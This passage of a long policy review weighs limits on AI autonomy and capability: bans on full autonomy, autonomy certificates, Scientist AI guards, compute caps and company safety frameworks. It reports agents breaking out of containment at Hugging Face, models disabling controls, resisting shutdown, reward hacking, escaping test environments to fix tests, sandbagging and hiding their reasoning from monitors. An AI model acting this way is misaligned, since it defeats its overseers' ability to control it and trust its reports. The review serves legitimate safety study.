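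Companies don't have to follow their ethicists' advice, but the example shows that writing code is a poor place to draw the line. A snippet that only calls a search tool does nothing that an ordinary tool call couldn't do. The claim of "no clear benefit" also fails if it covers all coding agents, because an agent that can run its own code can find and fix errors before a person has to look.

The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" suggests a narrower prohibition. It would allow an agent to write Python in a sandbox with no network connection and a fixed set of software libraries, but not on an unrestricted laptop with access to its owner's passwords.

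Mitchell came closer to this reading when she spoke to the Institute for Security and Technology. She still called an agent fully autonomous if it wrote and ran code in a sandbox, but said the risk was highest where people had removed every constraint. She added that sandboxes are not "bulletproof". Language models sometimes call functions that do not exist in a software library, and attackers have created the missing functions to gain access.

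Mitchell had once assumed that no one would let software execute untrusted code without human oversight, but by May 2025 she expected developers to release agents without any human constraints. She asked for better sandboxes, privacy protections and verification methods so that autonomy could increase safely. This suggests that part of her objection is to the present state of the technology, although the principle that humans should always keep some control would apply however much the technology improved.

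On the narrower reading, the apparent ban on a type of software is mostly a duty to set limits and make sure they hold. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models in internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their warning. A developer can therefore design an agent to be only partly autonomous and find that it behaves as a fully autonomous one. Mitchell and her colleagues had foreseen this problem and asked for methods to verify that agents cannot override the limits people set.

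Developers also have to decide what the constraints should cover. In *An ethicist's take*, the philosopher Robert Trumbull (2026) writes that the debate has focused too much on whether AI systems share human goals and too little on the methods they may use. He wants companies and policymakers to decide beforehand what an agent may not treat as a tool. In a hacking exercise, for example, they could rule out every computer that isn't part of the exercise, even if using one would help the agent win. This list is easier to write than a full account of human values, though somebody still has to enforce it.

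Other researchers have taken the prohibition as a challenge to agents in general. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to it directly and accepts that autonomous agents raise concerns about fraud, accountability and collusion between agents. It proposes that agents act within a scope that the user delegates, with authenticated credentials and a duty to serve the user's interests. A delegated scope is a predefined constraint, so on the narrower reading of the prohibition the two sides mostly agree. The paper also says that, with so much progress and investment, the question is no longer quite whether to build agents. Progress and investment make it reasonable to expect that companies will build agents, but they do not justify building them.

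*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with autonomous agents in which researchers found ten substantial vulnerabilities, and it raises the question of who is responsible for them. The results support the worry that these agents are hard to control, but to show that autonomy was the cause, someone would also have to test the same agents under closer supervision.

### Machines that choose their own goals

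In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reach a similar conclusion but define full autonomy differently. They use a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives set for it. At the second it can also adapt to changes in its surroundings, and at the third it can develop its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight.

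A system can meet one definition of full autonomy without meeting the other. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) argues that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the incident broke out of their containment to complete tasks people had assigned them, and set no goals of their own. If that is right, they did much of what Mitchell and colleagues feared without reaching Adewumi and colleagues' third level, and a rule that only forbade machines to choose their own goals would not have covered them.

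Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments. The first is that a machine might replace the goal it was given with one that threatens humanity's existence. Seven concern bad values and conduct, including social bias, deception, and "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score in training by an unintended shortcut. The other four are about cyberattacks, job losses, users' blind trust and the growing number of AI risks. Mitchell and colleagues cover several of these topics, but their case for drawing the line at the fifth level depends on what an agent's code can do, whatever its goal. Adewumi and colleagues explicitly reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their reasons will always apply.

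The evidence for the 12 arguments is uneven. Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which AI models tried to disable the controls on them, but as they mention, the testers had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal. This looks more like ruthlessly pursuing an assigned goal than inventing a new one. They also cite OECD figures for AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023. The rise is weak evidence about autonomy because it came a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when far more people began using chatbots that mostly just responded to users' messages. Job losses don't depend on full autonomy either, since a firm could replace ten clerks with one clerk and a closely supervised agent.

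Adewumi and colleagues reply to six counterarguments. One is that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, because for Immanuel Kant autonomy means acting on universal moral principles instead of desires. They answer that humans are autonomous and still wage wars and discriminate. A Kantian could respond that people who do these things are not acting autonomously. Adewumi and colleagues needed only to say that nobody knows how to build a machine that is autonomous in Kant's sense, or how to recognise one.

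Another counterargument is that keeping people in the loop slows society's progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. This reason for keeping people involved applies even where they don't improve safety, but it may not persuade a patient who wants a faster diagnosis.

Adewumi and colleagues include a lack of responsible oversight in their definition of full autonomy, so few people would openly defend it. The disagreement is about what counts as responsible oversight. A manager who looks through the logs once a week and a nurse who approves every dose are both overseeing a system. Adewumi and colleagues leave the choice to developers and other stakeholders in each field. This is sensible because a robot vacuum cleaner and a surgical robot need different supervision, but developers still have no answer to how much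 autonomy is too much.

### Autonomy as a setting

If the right amount of oversight depends on the use, developers could choose a level of autonomy for each use instead of forbidding one level everywhere. Mollick (2026) observes in *Agency and Agents* that AI now sometimes starts work without being asked, and argues that how people use or constrain its agency will shape the future. Feng and colleagues have worked out how developers might choose a level of autonomy and prove their choice to others.

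They recommend low autonomy for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and for users who want to learn a skill by practising it. They agree that the risks of their highest level, where the user has only a log and an off-switch, may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they would consider it where the information is so complicated that a user who intervenes makes the result worse. This exception needs care, because a user who can't follow the information also can't tell when the agent has gone wrong. They would also consider it in a closed environment, such as a sandbox or a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

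Feng and colleagues propose making the chosen level public through "autonomy certificates". These digital documents would state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. The library assistant's certificate might certify that, with a particular model and access to the catalogue and borrowers' accounts, the agent never goes above the level at which it consults the user. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the assistant.

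An outside body would issue the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later added a tool that could alter the library's database, the certificate would lapse until the body had reviewed the new version. A small update might get a quicker review.

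Certificates would help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators could focus on long-term planning in an agent that works mostly alone, and on whether an agent that consults its user does so at the right times. Certificates would also help developers who combine agents, because a group gets nothing done if every agent waits for instructions, and it may be hard to steer or audit if all of them work alone.

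The proposal has some practical problems. Many coding agents let users turn off approval requests, so an accurate certificate would have to state the highest level of autonomy a user can switch on, which may be far above the level most people use. Feng and colleagues' test, which rates an agent by how much help it needs, could also mislead the issuer. A very capable agent might need no help and get the highest rating, even though its developer had designed it to consult the user at every step. The issuer would need a separate test of whether the agent stops and asks. Certificates would also restrain developers only if customers, platforms or governments rejected agents that lacked one.

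A certificate is also reliable only if it describes the agent's environment accurately. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models in an environment that was meant to be closed. Feng and colleagues think a closed environment is one of two situations in which the highest level of autonomy may be justified. Before certifying an agent because it can't reach the outside world, the issuer itself would have to try to break out of the sandbox.

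## The view that intelligence itself should be capped

Sandboxes, approval steps and autonomy certificates work only if the people who design them anticipate how an agent might get around them. Some researchers conclude that developers should limit capability as well as autonomy, because a system that plans better than its overseers may find a way around these controls that they missed. Developers would have to set this limit before building a system, because it would be too late once they had built one that nobody could contain.

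### Why other limits might not hold

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a capable agent might work against its overseers. Nearly every goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so an agent with an ordinary goal may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim. While people can still defeat it, its best strategy may be to cooperate, or to appear to. Agreements tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and a large enough advantage in planning would remove that uncertainty.

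They also doubt that restricting access is enough. A sandboxed system can still influence the people who read its answers, and internet access alone gives a system a lot of power, since a person can now run an organisation entirely remotely. They expect extra computing power to make loss of control both more likely, because the agent will have more of the skills it needs to escape, and more harmful, because it can do more afterwards.

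Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which agents broke out of containment and tried to avoid detection. These incidents support the premise that containment is hard, but they are weaker evidence for a cap on intelligence, because better sandboxes might also have stopped the agents.

The argument doesn't apply to every system that outplays people. Wiener's checkers machines beat their programmers but threatened nobody, because they could only plan checkers moves. To be dangerous, a system would have to be able to account for its overseers and their safeguards in its plans, and have a goal that evading them would help it achieve.

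Bengio and colleagues build on this. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (roughly, access), and they claim that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A developer can limit intelligence by training a system for one narrow job, such as driving, but Bengio and colleagues would rather keep the intelligence and remove the goals and most of the affordances. Their proposal is an alternative to a cap for anyone who accepts the danger but wants the benefits of very capable systems.

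### Scientist AI

The proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model, which produces theories to explain its data, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. The world model weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before the model considers the data.

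The inference machine receives a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y. In principle it averages over every theory T, given the data D:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain a laboratory's results equally well, but one predicts a 40% chance that a new compound is poisonous and the other predicts no chance. An ordinary neural network may adopt either theory, whereas Scientist AI should average their predictions and answer 20%. Nobody can compute this average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate it.

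The system also needs unusual training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up the writers' goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing Bengio's idea, proposes that developers avoid this by recording measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts, and almost everything else as a report that somebody said something. The system learns only that a certain person claimed "global temperatures will rise by 1.5°C", and has to estimate whether the claim is true. If a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return a probability of 0.05.

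A system that predicts accurately can still be dangerous if it learns to make its predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding similar behavior, developers would train the system on a fixed set of data and never adjust it based on what happened after it answered. The system would also keep no memory between questions.

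Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. If a hospital's agent proposed deleting old patient records to free up disk space, the check would go like this:

1. Scientist AI works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, such as "do not harm patients". On one reading, losing somebody's allergy history counts as harm.
2. It estimates the probability that the deletion would break the rule on at least one plausible reading.
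3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the deletion or refers it to a person.

The system would also check its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing this prediction, it estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with saying nothing. It estimates a 30% chance of harm, so it withholds the prediction.

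Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so Scientist AI has to become more intelligent whenever agents do. They also acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. Another copy of Scientist AI could refuse such questions, but only if the person running the system leaves that check in place. They therefore also call for laws and treaties.

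### Results since the proposal

The main result so far is a theorem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the versions of the system that training might produce and group them by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous versions in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share. They prove that, under their assumptions,

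probability of getting a dangerous version ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that a dangerous version would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a version for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number in a trained system. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the system. The method for separating facts from claims is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

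There is less public evidence of progress on building the system. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. In late November LawZero's research page listed the proposal, an overview and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to act as guards. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards of roughly this kind in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four models as agents on digital office work and household tasks. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions as advice, or with predictions that could block an action. On the digital tasks, blocking raised all four models' scores for following safety rules by about 3 to 10 points, while advice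 lowered two models' scores. On the household tasks, blocking increased the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one model. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones.

Two of their other findings matter more for Scientist AI. The forecasts became less reliable further into the future, and a guard would need long-range forecasts to catch a long plan. Some of the safety gains also remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so accurate forecasts don't explain all of the benefit. The guard may have helped partly by making the agent reconsider. These guards did not have the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, so the results don't refute Scientist AI, but they are a reason to test it on long tasks before relying on it.

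Other papers suggest how to use such a guard when its forecasts are imperfect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes estimating harm as a range and basing the decision on its upper end, with the option to defer as well as to approve or refuse. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining Scientist AI's forecasts with independent verification and operational controls, for example when deciding whether to install a software patch.

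### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre proposes more direct limits on capability in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the essay's website says that nobody should build systems with all three until we can guarantee that they are secure.

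Developers could still combine two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car that is autonomous and very good at driving would be acceptable because driving is all it does. A program could predict the shapes of proteins better than any chemist but do nothing else. Aguirre calls the systems he wants "Tool AI".

The difficult case is a system that is general and highly intelligent but has little autonomy. As Feng and colleagues showed with their thought experiment, the same model can suggest search queries or run a whole project, depending on the software around it. A customer could therefore add the missing autonomy in an afternoon. Adding intelligence that the developer never trained into the model is much harder, so a cap on intelligence is more likely to last after the sale.

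Aguirre would enforce this by tracking and capping computing power. Training the largest models takes a great many specialised chips, so a regulator who tracks their use could notice a very large training run before it finishes. He wants standardised tracking of the computing power that AI uses, and hard caps enforced through both law and the hardware itself. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Liability matters because a cap on computing power doesn't measure autonomy, and a developer could stay below the cap and still build a system with all three properties.

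### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement asking for a ban on the most capable systems. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

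Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, signed the statement, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Prince Harry, Meghan and Steve Bannon as signers. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* listed Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's AI adviser. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on October 22, the day the statement was published.

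One signer, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had requested in 2023. But the ban would end once two conditions were met, so someone who expects superintelligence to be safe eventually could still sign. The first condition may be difficult to meet, because scientists would have to agree about the safety of a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build, relying on proofs and on experiments with weaker systems. The second depends on public opinion, and there is some evidence of where that stands now. In a poll quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that either condition had been met, and any law based on it would have to.

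### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) objects to proposals to build tools instead of agents. Branwen argues that tools will be less useful than agents, because a person has to approve and carry out everything a tool suggests. He also thinks tools will be less intelligent, because an agent can learn by trial and error what information to look for and how to learn, while a tool has only the information people give it.

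Developers may also find it hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The tool may itself be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

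The spread of coding agents shows that Branwen was right about demand, but his claim about intelligence is more contested. Defenders of tool AI reply that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict fixed data, and that the part that acts can be a thin layer on top. The most capable models could then remain predictors, and weaker agents could consult them. But if this is true, anyone who obtains the predictor could easily turn it into an agent by adding that layer.

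A different reply is that tools are useful enough. Bengio and colleagues describe how Scientist AI could do research without acting. It would propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would run them. This would suit a drug laboratory better than a company that needs to stop a cyberattack in the middle of the night. Aguirre goes further in Keep The Future Human, saying that Tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants and that companies would respond to computing caps by making smaller systems better and more specialised. This forecast is in some tension with his broad description of intelligence as the ability to "plan and execute activities". If intelligence includes carrying out plans, a developer can't remove all of a system's autonomy and leave its intelligence intact.

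Even if agents always outcompete tools in the market, that doesn't entitle developers to build them without limits. Safer products often lose to cheaper ones, which is a common reason for regulation. Branwen's argument does suggest that a company would change little by selling only tools if its competitors went on selling agents. Aguirre's answer is to make the cap a legal requirement, and some legislators have since proposed bans on superintelligence.

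### What a cap would measure

A developer can't obey a cap without knowing when a system is about to exceed it. Superintelligence is a poor threshold. The Decoder describes it as AI that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task, and Bloomberg Law as AI vastly more capable than humans. A system could be better than any person at hacking and still fall outside the first definition because it was bad at enough other things. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of uneven progress, and think the risks may grow steadily without any definite moment when AI becomes generally intelligent.

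Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is only a rough guide to capability. Better training methods get more from the same chips, and developers can train a small model to reproduce much of what a large one does. A model can also do better with more computing power while it works on a problem, which a limit on training alone would not cover. A cap on computing power would also restrict Scientist AI, though Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power and want it to be as capable as the agents it guards. Anyone who supports both proposals would have to exempt Scientist AI from the cap and then make sure that nobody turned it into an agent.

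Test scores are closer to what a cap is supposed to limit. The main problem is that a developer has to train a system before testing it, and the argument for a cap was that this may be too late. Scores can also be misleadingly low. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A model that scores below the cap today may also score much higher next month if somebody gives it better tools.

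The third option is to list abilities that no system may have, such as designing biological weapons or copying itself to other computers. Developers could still improve a system that translates poetry or predicts the weather. However, the list could omit an ability that nobody had thought of, and many dangerous abilities are also useful. Bengio and colleagues' list of worrying skills includes programming and long-term planning, which are much of what customers pay for. Training a model to find and repair security flaws would probably also teach it to find flaws that an attacker could use.

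Developers could combine these measures by using the amount of computing power each training run uses to decide which runs need close attention, and then testing for listed abilities at intervals during training. They could stop a run before the model reached the forbidden level. They would still have to decide how large a safety margin to leave, because a model may improve a great deal between tests.

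## The view that limits should follow measured danger

The largest AI companies also test their models at intervals, but they hold that a developer may keep making a system more capable, without any fixed limit, as long as its safeguards are strong enough for the dangers testers have measured. If the safeguards fall behind, the developer has to strengthen them or stop. Companies set out the details in a safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards or pauses to measured capabilities.

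### How a safety framework works

To write a framework, a developer lists the capabilities that could do the most damage and chooses tests for each one. It then sets the threshold at which each capability needs a response and decides what the response will be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern and covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability goes on the main list if it could plausibly cause harm of this size, tests can track it, nobody could do the same with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. Three capabilities qualify, and each has two thresholds.

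| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
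| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage inside the company. For all three capabilities, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for the Critical level.

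OpenAI's testers start with automated tests and add slower expert studies where necessary. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

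This restricts developers much less than a cap on intelligence or a ban on full autonomy would. OpenAI notes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability", since a company can also control who uses a model and what the model can access. Autonomy isn't on the main list. OpenAI classes the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction as a subject for research, and considers it mainly when a model is already dangerous in one of the three listed areas. A developer could therefore follow the framework and still build the kind of agent that Mitchell and colleagues wanted to prohibit.

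### What the companies promise and what they leave open

OpenAI's framework specifies what to test but is vague about how safe a system must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. If one executive thinks a 1% chance of disaster is "sufficiently" small and another thinks it must be below one in a million, both can say they are following the text. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

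The current version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. The doubling counts only if AI, rather than more staff or chips, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

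In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version also sets earlier alert thresholds, meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This is a sensible precaution because a model can improve a great deal between tests, but the company still has to judge how early the alert should come and whether the safeguards are adequate when it does.

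Developers have considerable choice in where they set thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep track of it. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's Critical threshold uses five times the 2024 pace as its measure of speed. The two thresholds trigger different responses, so the companies don't necessarily disagree about the danger, but no experiment has shown that either number is the right one.

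### OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company acted on early results while testing was still under way. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and that it had voluntarily told the White House.

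By then OpenAI had already stopped some other work in response to the July incident at Hugging Face. It had paused runs on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

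According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause was over by August 18, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test the safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research. It said in a separate statement that it had not paused all research, training or products. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had halted any part of AI development over safety.

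OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, based on evidence given in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the answers had been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer underneath.

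The same document describes OpenAI's response to the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also modelled a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

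OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it. The chain of thought is the working a model writes out before it answers or acts, and OpenAI checks its models partly by reading it. When testers told Astra to do worse than it could on an evaluation and hide the fact, it was able to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules without being told to. But its ability to avoid detection makes its perfect score on the cheating test harder to interpret, because a model that is good at hiding its reasoning could also hide that it had recognised a test.

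The episode gives the view some support. OpenAI delayed its best model and its largest training run, at what it called "great cost", before it was sure and when no law required it to. But the threshold deserves only part of the credit, because the two-week pause followed an accident caused by models that had not been rated Critical. Astra, the first model to get that rating, was not involved. A developer that waited for its models to cross the top threshold would have had no reason to stop in July.

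OpenAI may also not have done what it promised. The 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It did not halt all work on Astra on August 7, and on August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Arguably, the new security requirements were the missing specification, in which case the condition for a halt ended almost as soon as it began. That is a fair reading, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard for its most dangerous model after building it, and then decided for itself that the model had passed.

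### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic crossed a threshold in November 2026 with much less disruption. On November 2 it told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In an amended filing on November 10, which Zinner quotes, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. On November 9 it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going.

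The policy allows for this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. There is good reason to count expectations, because a model's test scores show how fast research was going while the model was being built. By the time the scores show a doubling, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a test result, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

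Anthropic did not halt development after crossing the threshold. The measures Zinner describes are mostly meant to monitor activity inside the company more closely. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic checks on its models' alignment, and further risk reports with outside review. As of November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications" of its own finding. Its earlier filing had touched on a limit to autonomy. According to Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews, Anthropic said it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible, and was considering policy changes to keep humans in control.

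Two companies each reported that they had reached a threshold for one of the most serious dangers they track. Both continued development, one after a partial pause and the other with more monitoring. This is consistent with the view, which requires only that safeguards match the danger, so reaching a threshold does not necessarily mean that development stops.

### Companies that write, judge and revise their own rules

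A company with a safety framework chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and can change the rules. It also loses money if it delays the model. This can worry critics even if they assume the company is acting in good faith, because people in such a position tend to resolve close calls in their own favour.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are some of the best evidence on this point, because METR has seen material that the public has not. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risks from automated research were low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

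In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, the claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This poses a difficulty for the view that limits should follow measured danger. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not very capable, then no one has yet shown that the safeguards meant to allow further progress can keep it low in more capable models.

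The third review concerned the doubling threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

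Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but readers could not have learned from it how close the decision was. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a separate METR assessment published the same day estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers still can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and it is a good safety reason for secrecy, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would say the same. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, read the public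 version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had.

Revisions are harder to judge, because a revision can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its policy that took effect between late April and early July 2026, and the company publishes marked-up copies that show every change. Companies also need to be able to revise their policies when they find flaws, as OpenAI did in August when it learned that its monitoring had been too narrow. Critics can fairly ask that a company not change a threshold just as one of its models is about to reach it, or at least that someone else approve the change.

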